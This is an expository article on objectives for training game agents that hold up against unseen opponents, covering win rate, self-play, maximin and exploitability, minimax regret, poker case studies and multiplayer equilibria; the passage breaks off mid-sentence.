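# Training game agents to be robust against unseen opponents: worst-case, regret and distributional objectives

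## Opponents in training and opponents at test time

Robustness to unseen opponents is a game-playing agent's ability to play well against players it never met in training. The subject is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and it takes most of its concepts from game theory. The usual training method rewards an agent for beating the opponents in its training pool. Because this method doesn't count losses to players outside the pool, an agent can do as well as possible in training and still lose to a weak player with unfamiliar habits. Researchers have therefore proposed stricter objectives: securing a minimum result against any opponent, limiting how far the agent falls short of the best possible reply, or guarding against a limited change in the mix of opponents.

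### Games, policies and payoffs

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward, while a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it may be random, choosing one move 60% of the time and another 40%. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case with several agents, in which each agent sees only its own observations and receives its own reward, and the probabilities of the game's next state depend on all the agents' actions. Here the learner is the agent in training, and an opponent is any other player whose policy the learner does not control.

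The learner's expected payoff $u(\pi, o)$ is its payoff when it follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows $o$, averaged over dealt cards, random moves and every other source of chance. In poker this is the average number of chips won per hand, and in chess or Go it can be the probability of winning.

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in poker or chess. Other games are general-sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs Powers and Shoham use in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The most damaging opponent in a zero-sum game is one that plays as well as possible for itself, but in a general-sum game an opponent may have to hurt itself to hurt the learner, which makes the worst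 case less plausible as a forecast.

A mixed policy picks at random among other policies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player throws each sign a third of the time. Its expected payoff is the average of those policies' expected payoffs, weighted by the probability of picking each. For example, if a poker player chooses before each hand to follow one policy with probability $p$ and another otherwise, the expected payoff is $p$ times the first policy's plus $1-p$ times the second's. So against a fixed opponent, no mixed policy has a higher expected payoff than the best policy in the mix.

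A best response to an opponent is a policy with the highest expected payoff against it. For example, the best response to a player who always throws rock is to always throw paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the learner an expected payoff of at least a fixed number, the value of the game, against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how far below that value its worst opponent can push its expected payoff. An equilibrium policy in a general-sum game need not have this guarantee. An equilibrium can also leave every player worse off than another outcome would, as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma,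 where the only equilibrium is for both players to defect although both would do better if they cooperated.

### The win-rate objective

Suppose a designer has a pool of opponents and a distribution $D$ that fixes how often each one appears. The ordinary training objective is the expected payoff

$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\,[\,u(\pi, o)\,].$$

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026), a paper on poker agents that adjust to new opponents, expresses performance against a pool this way. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, $J_D$ is the win rate. When an agent trains against a single opponent, $D$ puts all its weight on one policy.

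Fixing $D$ turns the game into a single-agent problem. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that opponents with fixed policies become part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response. The learner effectively plays one composite opponent, which secretly draws its type before each game. A perfect solution is a best response to that composite, but this guarantees nothing about how the agent performs against an opponent with no weight in $D$, and little about how it performs against one with a small weight. An agent can win 95% of its games and still lose every game to a player who makes up 5% of the pool.

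A small invented game shows how extreme this can be. The learner has two actions, A and B, and faces one of two types of opponent without knowing which. The table gives the learner's chance of winning with each action against each type.

| Learner's action | Against type 1 | Against type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 30% |

If the designer trains on type 1 alone, A wins every game and B wins one in five, so the learner settles on A. Training on an equal mix of the two types gives the same result. A then wins 50% of games on average and B wins 25%, so a policy that plays A with probability $p$ wins $25 + 25p$ percent, which is highest at $p = 1$. The learner again always plays A, and it never beats type 2. More training would not help, because this policy is already optimal for the training objective.

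The pool doesn't have to be lopsided to produce this result. If type 1 makes up a share $w$ of the opponents, A wins a fraction $w$ of games and B wins $0.3 - 0.1w$, so A stays ahead until $w$ drops below 3/11, or about 27%. Even if the designer expects type 2 in 70% of games, A still scores higher on this measure, winning 30% of games overall to B's 27%, although it loses every game against type 2. If type 2 then makes up 90% of opponents at test time, A wins only 10% of games, while B would have won 29%.

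Poker programs show much the same pattern as the example. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, took seven programs for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, built a model of each from its observed play, and computed a best response to each model. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. The response to a program called PsOpti4 won 137 against PsOpti4 and lost to all seven other programs in the tournament. The response to A60, a failed experiment with obvious weaknesses, won 2,170 against A60 and lost to everyone else by between 305 and 701. Despite those weaknesses, A60 beat each of the six responses trained on other programs. An approximate equilibrium policy, which was not tailored to any opponent, lost to none of the seven but won only 93 against A60.

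Some of this brittleness may come from the modelling. The models assumed that a program would call wherever its behaviour was unobserved, and a best response will exploit such a gap as readily as a real weakness. Even so, small differences between opponents substantially reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their makers had run the same equilibrium computation. The response to one of them won 75 against the other, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response made for that program.

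Agents can do worse even with an unfamiliar player trained by the same method. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents several times in simple grid-world games, changing only the random seed, then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam, the pair's average total reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest, where each agent saw less of what was going on. In an apple-gathering game, it fell by 0.3%. The size of the drop therefore depends on the game as well as the training, and it is small when players hardly need to respond to one another.

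For a long time, researchers rarely reported such figures. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) noted that most approaches respond optimally to the opponents they target but leave open how well they perform against others. Newer work more often tests agents against held-out opponents, which never appear in training. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to evolve game policies, one method won 78% of its games against five training opponents and 34% against five held-out ones.

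### Self-play and populations

A new game often has no good existing opponents, so the learner has to supply them. In self-play, it trains against current or past copies of itself. Zhang and colleagues classify the variants by how they choose the opponent. The simplest uses only the latest copy. Fictitious self-play samples uniformly from all earlier copies, and a prioritised version gives more weight to copies the learner still has trouble beating. Population training maintains a collection of policies, some of which may be trained only to exploit weaknesses in the others.

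*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes all of these as two nested loops. The inner loop trains one policy against a pool, and the outer loop decides what goes into the pool. Plain self-play is the case where the pool has one member. Seen this way, self-play keeps the win-rate objective and adds a rule for choosing $D$ and changing it during training. At each stage, the learner still moves towards a best response to a particular set of players.

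Whether that is good enough depends on the structure of the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the result between agents $v$ and $w$ is just the difference, $f(v) - f(w)$. In such a game the choice of training opponent makes no difference to the answer, since whoever the opponent is, the learner does best by raising its own rating. (It can make a difference to the speed of learning. If win probabilities follow the Elo formula familiar from chess, a far weaker opponent gives almost no signal, and self-play has the advantage of supplying opponents of about the right strength.)

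Rock-paper-scissors is the opposite case. A learner that keeps responding to its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It beats its predecessor each time but gets no better. The two-type game also has no single rating of the learner's actions, because A does better than B against type 1 and worse against type 2. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of the kind they study splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other. In most real games, then, beating the previous copy is some evidence of progress, but it is uncertain how much that progress helps against an unseen opponent.

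Players can stop cycling if each responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour rather than to the latest version. Fictitious play does this, and in two-player zero-sum games the players' average policies approach an equilibrium. Large neural-network learners only approximate the procedure, however, and the win rate in self-play, the score their designers see most often, is a poor guide to whether it is working. Two copies that adapt to each other will each win about half their games whether both are improving or both are drifting into narrow habits. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), the self-play win rate stayed near 50% while the win rate against a random player collapsed.

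### What a robust objective has to specify

A designer who wants more than a high $J_D$ must decide what to score, which opponents to consider, and whether those opponents may react to the learner.

The score can be either the payoff itself or regret, which is the payoff of a best response minus the learner's own payoff. B's 30% against type 2 is a low payoff, but its regret is zero because no policy does better against that type.

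As to which opponents count, the range runs from a single opponent, through a weighted population, to every opponent in some specified set. Between the weighted population and the full set lies the option of protecting against a limited collection $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions. For payoffs, one formula covers the whole range:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}\,[\,u(\pi, o)\,].$$

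If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $D$, this reduces to the ordinary objective. If it contains every distribution over the opponent set, the minimum is reached at the worst opponent. Widening $\mathcal{Q}$ strengthens the guarantee but usually lowers performance against the opponents the designer expects, much as the equilibrium poker policy won almost none of the 2,170 available against A60. "Every opponent" also needs a definition. In the two-type game it means two policies. In Go it could mean every legal way of playing or only the programs on a list, and a guarantee over the list does not extend to a program outside it.

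A standard may also set different requirements for different opponents. Powers and Shoham make the class of target opponents an explicit parameter. The learner's average payoff must come close to that of a best response against opponents in this class, and close to the maximin value against any others. The maximin value is the most the learner could guarantee without knowing the opponent. They add a separate requirement for play against copies of the learner. All three requirements must hold with high probability after a reasonable number of rounds.

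Opponents may also react to the learner. An opponent with a fixed policy can respond to moves within a game, as a poker player responds to a raise, and $u(\pi, o)$ already accounts for this. The formula takes the minimum after $\pi$ is chosen, so it also covers an attacker who studies a frozen learner and picks the most damaging reply. It does not cover an opponent that changes its behaviour from one game to the next because of what the learner did, unless the designer treats the whole series as one long game. Powers and Shoham illustrate this with tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3 a round, while always defecting earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. A learner will still defect if it assumes that its own moves don't affect the opponent's.

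The word "distribution" can mislead here because a related literature, on distributionally robust games, deals with uncertainty about the game itself. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025), each player maximises its worst-case return over a set of possible transition probabilities from a state and joint action to the next state. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, motivates this work by the gap between a simulator and the world in which the agent will operate, and mentions robustness to other agents' policies as a different line of work.

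The two problems overlap because a new opponent changes the transitions that the learner experiences. But Wang's model allows a separate disturbance for every state and joint action, and it can send the game to states that the original rules make impossible. A new opponent can only choose among legal moves, using the information available to it. Distributional robustness here concerns shifts in who the opponents are, with the rules and physics of the game held fixed.

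## Worst-case payoff and exploitability

The most cautious objective assumes that the learner will meet whichever opponent does it the most harm. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all policies that the rules allow an opponent to follow, the learner looks for a policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{o \in \mathcal{O}}\ u(\pi, o).$$

A maximin policy maximizes the learner's minimum expected payoff over all opponent strategies. Because the minimum is taken after the learner commits to a policy, the opponent may know the probability of each of the learner's moves, but not the outcomes of the random draws.

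### The minimax theorem

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who must announce a throw in advance gets −1 every time against an opponent who uses that information. This disadvantage disappears when players may randomise. A learner who plays each sign with probability 1/3 gets 0 on average against any opponent, even one who knows these probabilities.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same is true of a broad class of games:

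$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{o}\ u(\pi, o) \;=\; \min_{o}\ \max_{\pi}\ u(\pi, o) \;=\; v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. The theorem requires a zero-sum game between two players, each with a finite number of deterministic policies and free to mix them in any proportions. The expected payoff is then linear in each player's mixing probabilities. (Maurice Sion extended the theorem in 1958 to some payoff functions that are not linear.)

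Two-player limit poker meets these conditions because a deterministic policy specifies an action for every situation, and the number of such policies is enormous but finite. A neural network randomises move by move instead of picking a whole policy before the game, but Harold Kuhn showed that the two methods are equivalent for a player who remembers everything it has seen and done. A more serious problem is that a network of a given size cannot represent every mixture. The theorem covers the whole space of policies, so the two sides of the equation may differ when only the policies that one architecture can express are allowed.

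In such a game, a Nash equilibrium policy is always a maximin policy. Suppose $\pi^*$ and $o^*$ are in equilibrium. The opponent's gain is the learner's loss, so $o^*$, as a best response to $\pi^*$, minimizes the learner's payoff. Hence $\pi^*$ guarantees $u(\pi^*, o^*)$. Because $\pi^*$ is also a best response to $o^*$, any other policy gets at most $u(\pi^*, o^*)$ against $o^*$, so its worst case cannot be better.

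If the players in a two-player zero-sum game separately compute different equilibria, their policies still form an equilibrium together (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). The learner therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium its opponent has computed.

### Solving the two-type game

In the game with two types of opponent, action A wins 100% of games against type 1 and none against type 2, while B wins 20% against type 1 and 30% against type 2. A learner that plays A with probability $p$ wins a fraction $0.2 + 0.8p$ of games against type 1 and $0.3 - 0.3p$ against type 2. The first fraction rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $p = 1/11$. The learner then wins 3/11 of its games, about 27%, against either type, compared with a worst case of 20% if it always plays B and 0% if it always plays A.

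Calculating from the opponent's side gives the same number, as the theorem implies. If type 1 makes up 3/11 of the pool, A and B each win 3/11 of games, and the learner's best action wins more than that against any other mix of types.

This hardest mix is a poor training pool, though, because every policy wins exactly 3/11 of its games against it, including always playing A. An agent that trains on it to maximise its win rate has no reason to settle on $p = 1/11$, and could end up with a policy that never beats type 2. Brown and Sandholm describe the same problem in rock-paper-scissors. Always throwing rock is a best response to an opponent who throws each sign a third of the time, but it loses every round once the opponent switches to paper. A robust training procedure therefore has to make the learner mix its actions in the right proportions, as well as find difficult opponents.

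### Worst distributions and worst opponents

The hardest mix might suggest that a distribution of opponents can be more dangerous than any single one. For a given policy it cannot. The expected payoff against a distribution $Q$ is a weighted average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}[u(\pi, o)] = \sum_{o} Q(o)\, u(\pi, o) \;\ge\; \min_{o}\, u(\pi, o),$$

and an average is never below its smallest term. The two sides are equal when $Q$ puts all its weight on the worst opponent. If $Q$ can be any distribution over the opponent set, then, the worst distribution does exactly as much damage as the worst opponent, and both versions of the objective have the same solutions.

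The same is true of optimisation problems with no opponents. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that protecting against every distribution over a set of outcomes is equivalent to classical robust optimisation, which protects against each outcome separately. The two differ only when the designer rules out some distributions. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which each scenario's probability has a lower and an upper limit. If type 1's share of the pool must lie between 40% and 60%, always playing A wins at least 40% of games, compared with the 27% that the learner can guarantee against all mixes.

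### Exploitability and NashConv

Few trained agents attain the value of a game, so researchers measure how far they fall short. For a policy $\pi_i$ in seat $i$ of a two-player zero-sum game, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as

$$\varepsilon_i(\pi_i) = v_i - \min_{o}\, u_i(\pi_i, o),$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the game to that seat. In the two-type game, always playing A has an exploitability of 27 percentage points and always playing B one of 7.

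NashConv is a measure for a whole set of policies $\pi$, one per player. It adds up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i} \Big[\max_{\pi_i'}\, u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. In a two-player zero-sum game the $u_i(\pi)$ terms cancel, and NashConv equals $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. It is zero exactly when both policies are maximin, and it equals one policy's exploitability when the other policy has none.

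Researchers differ on whether "exploitability" means this whole sum or half of it. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a standard library of games and learning algorithms, defines the exploitability of a pair of policies as half their NashConv. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, do the same, and interpret the result as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. Halving also helps with large games of unknown value, because the value over a pair of games with the seats swapped is zero. Lanctot and colleagues use "exploitability" for the whole sum.

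Published poker results show the difference. Johanson and colleagues report an exploitability of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand for a player who folds every hand, while *Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, reports a NashConv of 1,500 for the same strategy. For symmetric games that end in a win or a loss, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a third scale, the win rate of the best response, on which a flawless policy scores 50% rather than zero.

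### Why win rates and ratings can mislead

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to throw paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

| Policy | Payoff against the rock-heavy player | Payoff against its own worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each sign a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
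| Rock-heavy | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The value of the game is 0, so each policy's exploitability is the last column with its sign reversed. Always throwing paper earns the most against the rock-heavy player, but it has the highest possible exploitability, four times that of the player it beats.

Averaging over more opponents doesn't remove the problem in a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example called the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc of radius 1 and the payoff to agent $v$ against agent $w$ is $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$. Every agent averages exactly 0 against the whole disc, because its wins on one side cancel its losses on the other. Yet an agent's exploitability equals its distance from the centre, so the agent at the centre ties with everyone, while an agent on the rim can lose by 1.

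If most opponents in the pool come from one side of the disc, the agents' average payoffs are no longer equal, and the agent with the highest average is on the rim. Average payoff and exploitability both increase along the line from the centre to that agent, so ranking the agents on this line from highest to lowest average payoff reverses their ranking from least to most exploitable.

Elo ratings inherit the problem. The system gives each player $i$ a rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

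$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proves that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If every pair of players meets equally often, a player's rating therefore depends only on how much it won, not on which opponents it beat. Maximizing the rating is then the ordinary win-rate objective on a different scale, with the tournament's entrants as the distribution of opponents.

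For example, rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, which predicts an even match between any two of them. If a second copy of scissors is added, rock wins two of its three matches and paper loses two of its three. The fitted ratings then put rock about 180 points above paper, which predicts that rock wins 74% of their matches. Rock still loses every match against paper, and adding the copy doesn't change any policy's exploitability.

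Real games have such cycles too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess. Preliminary experiments in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed that the Elo ratings of unchanged agents could move significantly when the set of agents in the evaluation changed.

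*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes alternatives to Elo that derive ratings from an equilibrium of a game played among the agents, though it notes that Elo is still widely used, including to compare language models. Copies of an agent do not distort the equilibrium ratings, but the ratings still depend on which agents took part. As Balduzzi and colleagues observe, an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

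Current evaluation practice is mixed. For example, *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) uses exploitability for games with hidden information and a rating system for games without it.

The best-documented case comes from poker competitions. Johanson and colleagues computed the exact exploitability of seven two-player limit hold'em programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Of these, Rockhopper ranked highest in the competition. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

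| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The two Hyperborean programs were less than half as exploitable as Rockhopper, but neither beat it. PULPO had the second-highest exploitability in the table and still won the competition's bankroll event, which rewarded total winnings against the other entrants. Its designers had accepted higher exploitability in return for larger wins over weak programs. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that an approximate best response revealed massive flaws in four later programs for no-limit hold'em, including top programs from the 2016 competition.

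### What caution costs against weak opponents

PULPO's result can also be read as a case against the worst-case objective. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws each sign a third of the time only breaks even on average against an opponent who always throws rock, when paper would win every round. Lanctot and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. Neural fictitious self-play, which approximates an equilibrium, ended with lower exploitability than two methods that train best responses to mixtures of earlier policies, but those methods won more against a fixed set of weaker players.

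The maximin objective scores a policy only against its worst-case opponent, so it ignores winnings missed against other opponents. Two maximin policies can differ greatly in how much they win from those opponents. In a position that is lost against perfect play, every move has the same guaranteed result, so the objective gives no reason to prefer a move that might trick a fallible opponent. Other objectives, notably minimax regret, do count missed winnings, while restricted responses allow some exploitability in return for larger wins over an expected opponent.

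The worst case may also be unrealistic. Even the least exploitable program in the 2010 table could lose 135 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a strong professional aims to win at least 50 thousandths. Johanson and colleagues thought the program was unlikely to lose that much to any opponent who didn't know its complete policy beforehand.

Defenders of the worst-case objective reply that maximising expected winnings requires a distribution of opponents, which the designer rarely knows. Rudolph and colleagues argue that identifying one may take too many resources or be impossible, and that such a distribution may not even exist. Brown and Sandholm point out that exploiting an opponent's habits during play is also risky, because a player who leaves equilibrium to do so becomes exploitable, and the opponent can change its habits at any moment.

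They also argue that equilibrium play does well in practice. Rock-paper-scissors is unusual because every throw has the same expected result against an equilibrium player, who chooses each throw a third of the time, so an opponent can't do worse by making mistakes. In a complicated game, even tying with an equilibrium policy is hard, and an opponent's errors help the learner even if it doesn't look for them. According to Brown and Sandholm, the programs that reached superhuman play in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all did so by trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than looking for opponents' weaknesses. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, low exploitability tends to bring reliable wins even when it isn't zero.

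This reply is stronger when the goal is just to win than when the margin matters. In the earlier poker experiments, the approximate equilibrium policy beat the weak A60 but won less than a twentieth as much as a best response did. That difference hardly matters if a match counts only as won or lost, but it can decide who finishes first in a tournament that adds up chips, as it did in the bankroll event.

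### General-sum games

In a general-sum game, an opponent willing to hurt itself can make the worst case useless for choosing a policy. On a narrow road, another driver who is willing to die can force a crash whatever the learner does. Every policy then has the same worst-case payoff, so careful and reckless driving score equally under the maximin objective.

The worst-case guarantee can be nearly worthless even when the other player isn't hostile. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a game in which two players each choose $a$ or $b$ and receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The maximin policy is to choose at random, which guarantees 1/2. With ten options, it guarantees only 1/10, while a learner that matched its partner's habitual choice would get 1.

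An equilibrium policy doesn't help here. Both players choosing $a$ is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing $b$, so each outcome has a NashConv of zero because neither player gains by switching alone. But a player who learned $a$ in one training run gets nothing when paired with one who learned $b$ in another. Outside two-player zero-sum games, NashConv measures the distance from an equilibrium but doesn't bound how much payoff the learner can lose with a new opponent or partner.

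MacQueen and Wright therefore use a measure they call vulnerability, which compares a player's payoff in training with its payoff against the worst others in a chosen set $S'$:

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s, S') = u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i} \in S'} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i}).$$

Here $s$ is the set of policies that trained together. The designer can exclude suicidal drivers from $S'$, for instance by admitting only policies that self-play could produce. This addresses the objection about absurd opponents but doesn't help in the matching game. Self-play produces both conventions there, so a player who learned $a$ still has a vulnerability of 1.

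### Three or more players

With a third player, equilibrium and maximin policies can differ even if the payoffs always sum to zero. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, and players 1 and 2 each attack one of the other two players. A successful attack takes $\beta$ points from its victim, an attack on a defending player takes nothing, and two players who attack each other break even.

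In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other, and all three score 0. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would gain $\beta$ from player 0 and lose $\beta$ to player 2, so it has no reason to switch. If players 1 and 2 switch together, each gains $\beta$ and player 0 loses $2\beta$. Player 0 could have guaranteed itself 0 by defending instead of relaxing. The definition of equilibrium covers only changes by one player at a time, so it gives no protection when two players change together, whether by agreement or by accident.

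An equilibrium strategy can do badly even when no opponent is trying to harm the player. Brown and Sandholm describe the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and takes its own place in it, they are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. A learner could instead use a maximin policy that treats all the other players as one opponent, but in six-player poker that would mean preparing for five colluding opponents at every table.

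MacQueen and Wright explain that in many-player games, the usual self-play algorithms can settle into behaviour that the players have coordinated through their shared training history. A policy taken out of that group can no longer use that history to coordinate. Without it, the policies may not form an equilibrium even when all the players come from the same group.

Strong results in multiplayer games support the methods behind them more than the worst-case objective. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em with a policy that didn't adapt to its opponents' habits, but its algorithms aren't guaranteed to find an equilibrium in that game. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes an agent that played an exact equilibrium policy and defeated a variety of realistic opponents. Brown and Sandholm, who developed Pluribus,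 argue that the goal in six-player poker should be to beat strong humans consistently, not to satisfy a particular game-theoretic definition.

MacQueen and Wright offer a reason why such policies might work, which depends on two conditions. The first is that a player's payoff is the sum of its results in separate two-player constant-sum games against each of the others. The second is that every equilibrium of the whole game is also an equilibrium in each of these two-player games. If both conditions hold, von Neumann's guarantee applies to every pairing, so the player's total has a guaranteed minimum whatever the others do. Offense-Defense meets the first condition but not the second, because players 1 and 2 could each gain by attacking player 0 if that pairing were the whole game.

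If a game nearly satisfies both conditions, the vulnerability of policies from a broad class of self-play algorithms is still provably bounded. Experiments suggest that self-play in Leduc poker reaches a region of policies where the conditions nearly hold. That the same is true of six-player hold'em, a vastly larger game, is still a conjecture.

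## Minimax regret over opponents

Minimax regret minimizes the learner's largest regret against any opponent, where regret is the difference between the highest payoff any policy could get against that opponent and the learner's own payoff. The maximin objective considers only the learner's lowest payoff, so it ignores how much more the learner could have won against other opponents.

### From statistics to games

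Minimax regret comes from the study of decisions made without probabilities. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, credit it to Leonard Savage, who wrote *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), and credit the maximin principle to Abraham Wald. In that setting, the decision maker doesn't know the state of the world. An action's regret in a given state is the best result available in that state minus the action's result. The decision maker picks the action whose largest regret across the possible states is smallest.

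In a game, the uncertainty is about other players. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, considered players who don't know one another's types (what the others want, for example) and have no probabilities for them. They defined an equilibrium in which each player minimizes its maximum regret, and proved that every finite game has one if players can randomize. Renou and Schlag (2010), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, extended the idea to players who are unsure whether their opponents are rational and what they expect. When they applied it to firms setting prices, the best policy was to randomize prices, which fits the spread of prices seen in experiments and real markets.

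In these equilibria, every player follows the rule. Training one robust agent requires only an objective for the learner and a set $\mathcal{O}$ of opponent policies, which may follow any rule or none.

### Regret for a learned policy

The learner's regret against opponent $o$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, o) = \max_{\pi'}\, u(\pi', o) - u(\pi, o),$$

and a minimax-regret policy attains

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{o \in \mathcal{O}}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, o).$$

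Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the learner plays a best response. The comparison is demanding because the learner must use one policy against all opponents, while the best response $\pi'$ can differ between opponents, as if the opponent were known in advance. The learner's policy can still react to what it observes during the game.

Some papers, including *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026), call this quantity exploitability. It differs from policy regret, which accounts for how an opponent would have reacted over repeated play.

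Regret makes no difference if the designer already has a distribution $D$ of opponents. The expected regret is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', o)\big] - J_D(\pi),$$

and the first term doesn't depend on the learner. Minimising expected regret is therefore the same as maximising the ordinary objective $J_D$. The two part ways only when the designer takes a worst case over opponents or distributions.

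### The two-type game again

In the game with two types of opponent, the best response to type 1 is A, which always wins, and the best response to type 2 is B, which wins 30% of games. A learner that plays A with probability $p$ has a regret of $0.8(1-p)$ against type 1 and $0.3p$ against type 2. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 8/11$, where each is about 22 percentage points.

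| Policy | Wins against type 1 | Wins against type 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 30 points |
| Minimax regret (A with probability 8/11) | 78% | 8% | 22 points |
| Maximin (A with probability 1/11) | 27% | 27% | 73 points |
| Always B | 20% | 30% | 80 points |

The maximin policy gives up 73 points against type 1 to win 27% against type 2. The minimax-regret policy does almost the reverse, because a learner has much more to gain against type 1. The minimax-regret policy wins more games than the maximin policy if type 1 makes up more than 3/11 of the opponents, and fewer if less.

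If we add a third type that no policy can beat, every policy's worst-case payoff falls to zero, so the maximin objective no longer distinguishes between policies. Even a best response to type 3 wins nothing, so every policy has zero regret against it and the regret solution is still $p = 8/11$. Adding an opponent that every policy always beats would not change the regret solution either, because every policy would have zero regret against it.

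Dennis and colleagues prove that this advantage holds more generally for environments, and their argument carries over to opponents with fixed policies. Suppose that every achievable payoff counts as either a success or a failure, that payoffs within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then a minimax-regret policy does too, because the successful policy's regret can't exceed the spread within a class, while a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has regret at least as large as the gap.

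The two-type game doesn't meet these conditions, because no policy does well against both types. The regret solution there wins 8% of games against type 2. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) recommends worst-case payoff when results below some threshold must be avoided above all else, as in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid falling far short of what was possible.

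Minimax regret also requires that a point lost to one opponent matter as much as a point lost to another. If games against type 2 were worth ten times as much, the regret against that type would be $3p$, and the solution would move from $p = 8/11$ to $p = 4/19$.

### The game against an adversarial prior

Villin and colleagues work on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. They set up a game between the learner, which picks a policy, and an adversary they call nature, which picks a prior, meaning a probability distribution $\beta$ over a finite set of partners. Neither sees the other's choice. For this to be a sensible objective, the result should not depend on who would have gained by moving second, so the game needs a value:

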